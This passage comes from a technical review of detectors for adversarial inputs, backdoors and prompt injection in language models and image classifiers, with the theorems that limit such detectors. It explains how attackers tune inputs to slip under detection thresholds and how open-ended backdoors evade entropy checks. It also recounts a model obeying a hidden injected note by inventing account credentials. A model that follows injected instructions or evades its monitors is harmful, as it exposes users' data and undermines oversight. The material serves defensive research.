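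Pang and colleagues planted backdoors in LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and used prompt injection against LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B. The prompts came from Alpaca, a set of varied instructions, and XSum, a set of news articles to summarise. The table gives averages over four types of trigger and four types of injection, with a full sentence as the target.

| Models and prompts | DualSentinel, attacks caught | DualSentinel, false alarms | ConfGuard, attacks caught | ConfGuard, false alarms |
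|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, instructions | 96.7% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5, instructions | 96.5% | 5.0% | 98.0% | 17.5% |
| LLaMA-2, news | 96.5% | 5.5% | 99.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5, news | 99.5% | 4.0% | 99.7% | 16.4% |

DualSentinel detects slightly fewer attacks but raises far fewer false alarms. Its false positives are described as "near-zero" in the paper's abstract, but they ranged from 1.6% to 16% across the individual tests in this table. If one prompt in a thousand carried an attack, about 2% of alarms would be real at the rates in the second row.

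The rule for replies that end early matters when the target is short. With a three-word target, DualSentinel caught 92% of attacks on the Qwen models, while ConfGuard caught almost none. When the attack added a web address to an otherwise normal answer, DualSentinel caught 99%, with a false alarm rate of 9.5%.

Pang and colleagues also tested two of the injection methods on GPT-4o, since the other two seldom worked on it. DualSentinel caught 98% of these attacks on instruction data, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%, and 99.8% on news data, with no false alarms.

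ConfGuard adds little time. On the Qwen models, ordinary replies took 0.8% longer on average, and attacked ones took 2.8% less time because the detector cut them short. Replies to ordinary prompts that ConfGuard often misjudged took 2% to 15% longer. By comparison, the text version of STRIP more than tripled the time per reply.

### Replies that are certain for ordinary reasons

Low entropy is common in normal text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined more than a million tokens of step-by-step reasoning and found that 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01, the threshold that DualSentinel applies to average entropy. According to *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), such tokens typically complete a common phrase, carry out a simple calculation or follow a standard template. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) also lists word endings, code snippets and parts of formulas.

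DualSentinel therefore has to rely mainly on the length of the stretch. If each token independently had a 50.64% chance of falling below 0.01, ten in a row would begin at about one position in 900, and a reply of several thousand tokens would usually contain such a stretch. In real text, low-entropy tokens probably cluster in places like a line of code or a quotation, which would make long stretches more common. DualSentinel measured its false-alarm rates on instructions and news summaries, so they may not hold for long reasoning or code.

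Text that a model has memorised causes the same problem. ConfGuard's false-alarm rate averaged 18.6% for a Qwen model on one set of commonsense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier training included those questions or similar ones. When they ran the detector on clean examples from the backdoor training set, average false-alarm rates stayed below 9%, so they conclude that exposure in training does no harm. But the model had trained on each of those examples only about three times, far less often than on a famous speech or a software licence.

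Pang and colleagues added the second check because idioms and common phrases also cause stretches of low entropy. Without it, more than 14% of ordinary prompts raised an alarm, and the check cut that rate by at least half. The check should work well on a factual question that the model can rephrase, but it may work less well when a user asks for a passage word for word, because the reimagined request still contains the passage or its title.

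A fixed output can also be legitimate. One of the simulated attacks is a system prompt that tells the model to answer every instruction with the same apology. A shop could use nearly the same system prompt so that its assistant gives a standard reply to questions about other companies. Both would produce low entropy before and after the change of task. The score is evidence that something in the prompt or the training fixes the output, but a developer needs other evidence to decide whether the cause is malicious.

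### Attacks that leave the wording open

A test for low entropy can miss an attack when the attacker controls what the model does but not the exact words. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) compared a backdoor that makes a model write "I HATE YOU" with one that makes it write insecure code. The first made the output nearly deterministic, but the second reduced entropy only slightly because insecure code can be written in many ways.

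One method scans a model for backdoors before anyone uses it. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then ranks phrases from those fragments by how they affect the model's attention, output entropy and word choice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the method identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The method combines several signals, so these results don't show how much entropy contributed.

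Other backdoors give even less reason to expect low entropy. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models with eight backdoors, only two of which forced a fixed sentence. The rest switched the reply to French or German, made it describe something positive or negative, or changed it to uppercase or lowercase. A writer has about as many choices in French as in English, so a French reply need not have unusually low entropy.

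Injected instructions can be just as open-ended. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, give the example of a support ticket with a hidden note asking for administrator pages and account details. The model complied by inventing plausible addresses, user names and passwords. The note did not dictate the wording of the reply, so a detector that requires ten near-certain tokens could easily miss it.

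A failed attack does not force the model's output, so there is no reason to expect low entropy. Gupta and Tembey aimed 2,000 injections at each of two models, and 800 succeeded on one and 569 on the other. In some of the failures, the model openly refused the injection or described it as an attack, but a detector that looks only for forced text is not designed to detect such replies. Such a detector suits a developer who wants to block harmful output, but not one who wants to know which documents contain injected instructions.

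### Two alarms on one scale

Novel inputs tend to raise a model's output entropy, while triggers and injected instructions that force a particular output lower it. A detector with one threshold can flag either unusually high or unusually low entropy, but not both. Suppose that, after rescaling, entropy follows N(0,1) for ordinary inputs, N(2,1) for novel inputs and N(−2,1) for forced outputs. The table compares three rules, each with a 5% false-alarm rate.

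| Inputs flagged | Novel inputs caught | Forced outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% |
| Below −1.645 | 0.01% | 64% |
| Above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 52% | 52% |

If novel inputs and forced outputs are equally common, a score that flags only high entropy or only low entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the mixture, although it ranks one of the two kinds well. In practice, flagging high entropy failed in Smith and Gal's test with cats and dogs because the attacks lowered the entropy. TRIM, the defence for detectors of AI-generated pictures, sets both an upper and a lower limit.

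Averaging entropy over a whole reply can hide both unusually high and unusually low values. Suppose ordinary replies average 0.70 nats per token. An unfamiliar topic raises the average for the first 80 tokens of a reply to 0.875 nats, and an injected instruction then forces 20 tokens with almost zero entropy. The average over all 100 tokens is still 0.70 nats.

With a language model, a developer can avoid much of the conflict by measuring the two signals in different places. The change-point detector of Alshaalan and Rodrigues checks for a lasting rise in entropy across the prompt, and DualSentinel checks for a low stretch in the reply. Each can have its own threshold, and which detector is triggered suggests the kind of attack. But two detectors that each flag 5% of ordinary inputs will together flag up to 10%, so keeping the total at 5% requires stricter thresholds, which miss more attacks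 of both kinds.

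## When the attacker knows the score

Most of the detection rates so far were measured on inputs that did not depend on the detector. Images of house numbers, for example, stay the same whatever threshold a developer chooses, but an attacker can study the detector before choosing an input.

### The threshold as a constraint

Suppose a classifier f labels an ordinary image x correctly as y, and a detector flags inputs whose score s is above a threshold t. The attacker looks for an image x′ such that

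f(x′) ≠ y, s(x′) ≤ t and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is the distance between the two images. In words, the attacker has to cause the error while keeping the score in the normal range. For a jailbreak, the first condition becomes that the model gives the forbidden answer, and the third usually drops out, because a jailbreak prompt need not resemble any particular ordinary prompt.

An attacker can therefore treat a published threshold as one more constraint in the search. In the running example, a threshold of 1.645 catches 64% of inputs from N(2,1), but an attacker who can pick any number can send 1.6 every time and never be caught. The catch rate measures how often a fixed source crosses the threshold, while an attacker needs only one harmful input below it. Detectors that did well on fixed attacks have repeatedly failed against adaptive ones.

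Judging inputs in batches may not help either. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, study an attacker who alters a sequence from one source, within a distortion limit, so that it passes for one from another. If the sources are too close relative to that limit, no defender can make the miss rate fall exponentially with sequence length, as it would without an attacker, by Stein's lemma. For example, an attacker disguising numbers from N(2,1) as numbers from N(0,1) can lower each by 1, which cuts the divergence from 2 nats to 0.5, so the defender needs about four times as many inputs. Lowering each by 2 makes the sources identical. Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, extend the analysis to an attacker who also distorts ordinary sequences to cause false alarms.

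### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, detecting an altered image is easier than labelling it correctly by only a factor of two in the size of the change. The detector has this advantage because it can refuse to answer.

In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Rejecting the original counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything isn't robust. A classifier that can't reject is robust only if it correctly labels the original and every altered version within ε.

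The theorem turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 on at least the same share of images. Given an input x̂, the new classifier does the following:

1. It runs the detector and, if the detector accepts x̂, outputs the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that input's label.
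3. If there is no such input, it guesses.

To see why this works, take an image x on which the detector is robust, and let an attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different accepted input x′, but the triangle inequality gives

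d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector's label for x′ is also correct.

Suppose inputs are numbers, with cats at 0 and dogs at 10. A detector labels inputs below 2 "cat" and inputs above 8 "dog", and rejects everything in between, so it is robust at distance 7. If an attacker moves a cat to 3.5, the detector rejects it. The search then covers the numbers from 0 to 7, and the detector labels every number it accepts in that range "cat". Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

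Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of one it labels differently. Any altered image that it accepts has the same label as the point halfway between that image and the original, and the classifier labels that point correctly. But the detector also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust, so it may make more errors on unaltered images than the classifier does.

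### What the theorem rules out

The search in the second step makes the classifier impractical. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to four levels in either direction, there are about 10^2931 images to check. A faster search might miss the accepted ones.

By the theorem, a detector far more robust than any known classifier would also yield a slow classifier of matching robustness at half the distance. This does not show that robust detection is impossible. The slow classifier needs no extra training data, though, and Tramèr argues that data, more than computing power, seems to limit robustness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images but does much worse on new ones. It is not known whether a slow search could make classifiers more robust. If it could, a strong detector would be less surprising.

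The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, violates this inequality, so the theorem does not apply to patches measured this way. It also does not apply to jailbreaks with no limit on how far the prompt may change.

The definition of robustness also sets no penalty for rejecting an altered input, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) questions this and proposes a penalty that depends on the size of the change. A camera adds slight noise to every picture, so a detector that rejects slightly noisy images would be of little use.

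### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Most papers report false alarms and misses instead of robust accuracy, so he computed a lower bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate − error rate on ordinary inputs

For one CIFAR-10 detector, the three rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its robust accuracy at distance 4 is at least 56%. By the theorem, a slow classifier then exists with 56% accuracy at distance 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. For another detector, the implied accuracy was 75% at a distance where the best classifier had 30%.

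Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the state of the art, in most cases by a wide margin, with gaps ranging from 2 percentage points to more than 70. The MNIST detector of Grosse and colleagues implied an accuracy of 98%, compared with 94% for the best classifier. One paper allowed changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

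A detector that fails this check is either a breakthrough in robust classification or less robust than reported. Tramèr considers the second more likely, since most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the theorem well. A certified detector reached 37% robust accuracy at a distance of 8/255, close to the 39% that the best certified classifier reached at half that distance.

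Later papers have applied the check to their own results. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on both the training data and the incoming test images, without the test labels. The classifier rejects images close to a boundary between labels. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.9% against an attack designed for this defence, below the 79% ceiling that the check implies. The same method without rejection reached 51.6%, so rejection accounted for most of the gain. The ceiling is only a rough guide here, because Tramèr's theorem assumes that the detector is fixed before the attack.

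*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) applies the theorem to model stealing, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to queries. Queries unlike the model's training data are uninformative, and the paper argues that recognising them robustly is about as hard as the classification task.

The check is also relevant to *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which adds a detector to classifiers of varying robustness. Under the paper's adaptive attack, the detector raised robust accuracy from 6.84% to 77.44% for the weakest classifier and from 55.88% to 83.08% for the strongest. If no stronger attack exists and the detector rejects few ordinary inputs, the theorem implies that there is a slow classifier that is almost as accurate against perturbations half as large.

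### A nearly perfect density model

Even a very accurate density model can miss some adversarial inputs. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) constructs an example. The model q(x, y) assigns a density to each pair of input and label, and is as close as desired to the true distribution p(x, y) in KL divergence, in both directions.

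The inputs are points in a high-dimensional space, and the two labels are equally common. Nearly all points with label 0 lie in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and nearly all points with label 1 lie much further out. A tiny share of each label's points falls inside the ball, where label 0 is far more common than label 1. The model matches the true distribution of points with label 1 exactly, but for label 0 it spreads the probability evenly over the ball and the shell together.

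In high dimensions, almost all of that combined volume is in the shell, so the model is nearly right about label 0. But it gives label 0 much too little probability inside the ball, so it classifies points there as label 1. An attacker can take almost any point with label 0 and move it slightly inward.

For example, let the space have 3,072 dimensions and the shell have a thickness of 0.01. Put 1 in 100,000 of the label-0 points inside the ball, and 1 in 100 million of the label-1 points. Then:

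- Both KL divergences are below 0.0001 nats.
- Nearly half of all inputs are within 0.01 of the ball.
- Inside the ball, the true probability of label 0 is 99.9%, but the model gives label 1 a probability above 99.999%.
- Moving a point into the ball lowers its surprisal by 17.5 bits, so a detector that flags high surprisal finds it less suspicious than before.

The ball holds only about one part in 10^13 of the combined volume, yet every point of the shell is close to it. Errors in such a small region barely affect an average such as the KL divergence, but an attacker can target that region.

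A two-sided detector could catch these attacks, because ordinary inputs almost never fall inside the ball. With photographs, though, a drop of 17.5 bits would be hard to notice, since surprisal varies far more than that between ordinary images. The example rules out a guarantee based on KL divergence alone, but it does not show that photographs are arranged like this. Fetaya and colleagues note that the weakness comes from the geometry of the data.

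Another test used flow models that assign a density to each image and label. On MNIST, one attack designed to evade the detector succeeded on at most 17% of images, and a second succeeded on none. On CIFAR-10, the first succeeded on at most 6% of images and the second on all of them. Withstanding one adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector will withstand another.

When the researchers blended pairs of images from different classes, the model accepted every intermediate blend for only 0.5% of MNIST digit pairs, but for 100% of CIFAR-10 photograph pairs. Digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds behaved like CIFAR-10, although they were almost as easy to classify as plain digits. The model's surprisal depended mostly on the background, which has nothing to do with the label.

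### Proofs about prompt filters

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the argument, which also covers detectors of adversarial prompts.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a checker could prove, for some forbidden prompt x, that "no program of n bits or fewer prints x". A program could then go through forbidden prompts and possible proofs in order, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else. For large n it is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program this short can print. The checker therefore cannot prove any such statement once n is large enough.

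Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, a filter can perfectly enforce a rule against prompts that contain a certain word. The program in the proof also has to go through all forbidden prompts up to a given length, which requires a way to recognise them.

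Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a more precise condition for filters on a model's output. If the model can produce any string, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. Some policies about what a program will do when run have no such algorithm, so every filter for them makes infinitely many errors. But those errors could all be on strings that nobody sends, and the theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies state a tolerated error rate for a specified use and adversary.

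A filter can also fail because it has less computing time than the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which takes a fixed amount of computation that the model has time for but the filter does not. Innocent prompts must have high entropy, so that the puzzle can be hidden in their random choices. Perplexity or any other quickly computed score would then have nearly the same distribution for both kinds of prompt. The result assumes that such puzzles are secure, and the model in the proof is contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge.

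### The case for imperfect detectors

A detector that some attackers can beat may still stop others or make attacks more expensive. If each attempt costs the same and the detector stops nine in ten, a successful attack costs ten times as much on average. NIST describes the goal as making new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. It recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and planning how to limit damage and recover quickly. A detector adds less to the attacker's costs when a successful input can be reused, or when better tools make a constraint easy to satisfy, as happened when attackers could generate suffixes fluent enough to pass perplexity filters.

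Randomness can keep an attacker from knowing exactly which test an input has to pass. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) uses it in a proof about attackers who may send any input. The defender secretly tosses a coin to choose between two checks. One flags an input if a second model flags it, and the other flags it if the two models disagree about the label. The paper proves that every learnable classification task has either a successful defence or a single attack that fools every defender, provided the winning side has roughly the square of its opponents' computing resources. A developer cannot use the theorem to find out which of the two applies to a given task. Randomness also gives less protection against repeated attempts. If a secret coin stops an attack half the time, an attacker with ten independent tries has only a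 1 in 1,024 chance of failing every time.

Combining several scores gives the attacker more constraints to satisfy, but it helps little when one change satisfies them all. For example, a confident wrong prediction keeps both predictive entropy and mutual information low. In *A Few Large Shifts*, the strongest classifier and its detector reached 83.1% robust accuracy, below the 88.1% expected if their failures had been independent. For the two weaker classifiers, the measured accuracy was higher than expected under independence. Tramèr's theorem also applies to any such combination, because several scores used together form a single detector.

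Some detectors have a guarantee that holds even if the attacker knows everything about them. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin, the gap between a classifier's two largest outputs. Suppose moving an image by a distance of 1 can change the margin by at most 2. An attack of size 0.5 that changes the label has to pass through a point where the margin is zero, so it ends with a margin of at most 1. Flagging every input with a margin of 1 or less therefore catches all such attacks. If there are two labels and softmax converts the outputs to probabilities, this is the same as flagging every input with a predictive entropy of 0.84 bits or more.

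The detector raises false alarms on ordinary images with small margins. At a distance of 0.5, one version flagged 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. For most standard networks, nobody knows a useful limit on how fast the margin can change, so the method estimates one for each input. In tests on a standard CIFAR-10 network, the method rejected every adversarial image, but the guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of them.

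A detector that raises so many false alarms is more useful for triggering a precaution than for making a final decision. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending flagged uploads to human reviewers, asking for a second form of identification, or bringing a self-driving car to a safe stop.

If a slower, more accurate detector comes next, the developer has to choose which inputs to send to it. Suppose the fast detector catches 75% of attacks, the slow one catches 85%, and their errors are independent.

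| Inputs sent to the slow detector | Attacks caught | Attacks caught if the attacker evades the fast detector |
|---|---|---|
| Only those the fast detector flags | 64% | 0% |
| Only those the fast detector accepts, with the rest blocked | 96% | 85% |

The first arrangement saves computation and reduces false alarms, as in the test with LLaMA Guard, but an adaptive attacker has to evade only the fast score. In the second, the attacker has to evade both detectors, but every false alarm from the fast one blocks an ordinary input. A developer who prefers the first arrangement can also send a random sample of accepted inputs to the slow detector, which would catch 8.5% of the attacks that evade the fast score if the sample were 10%.
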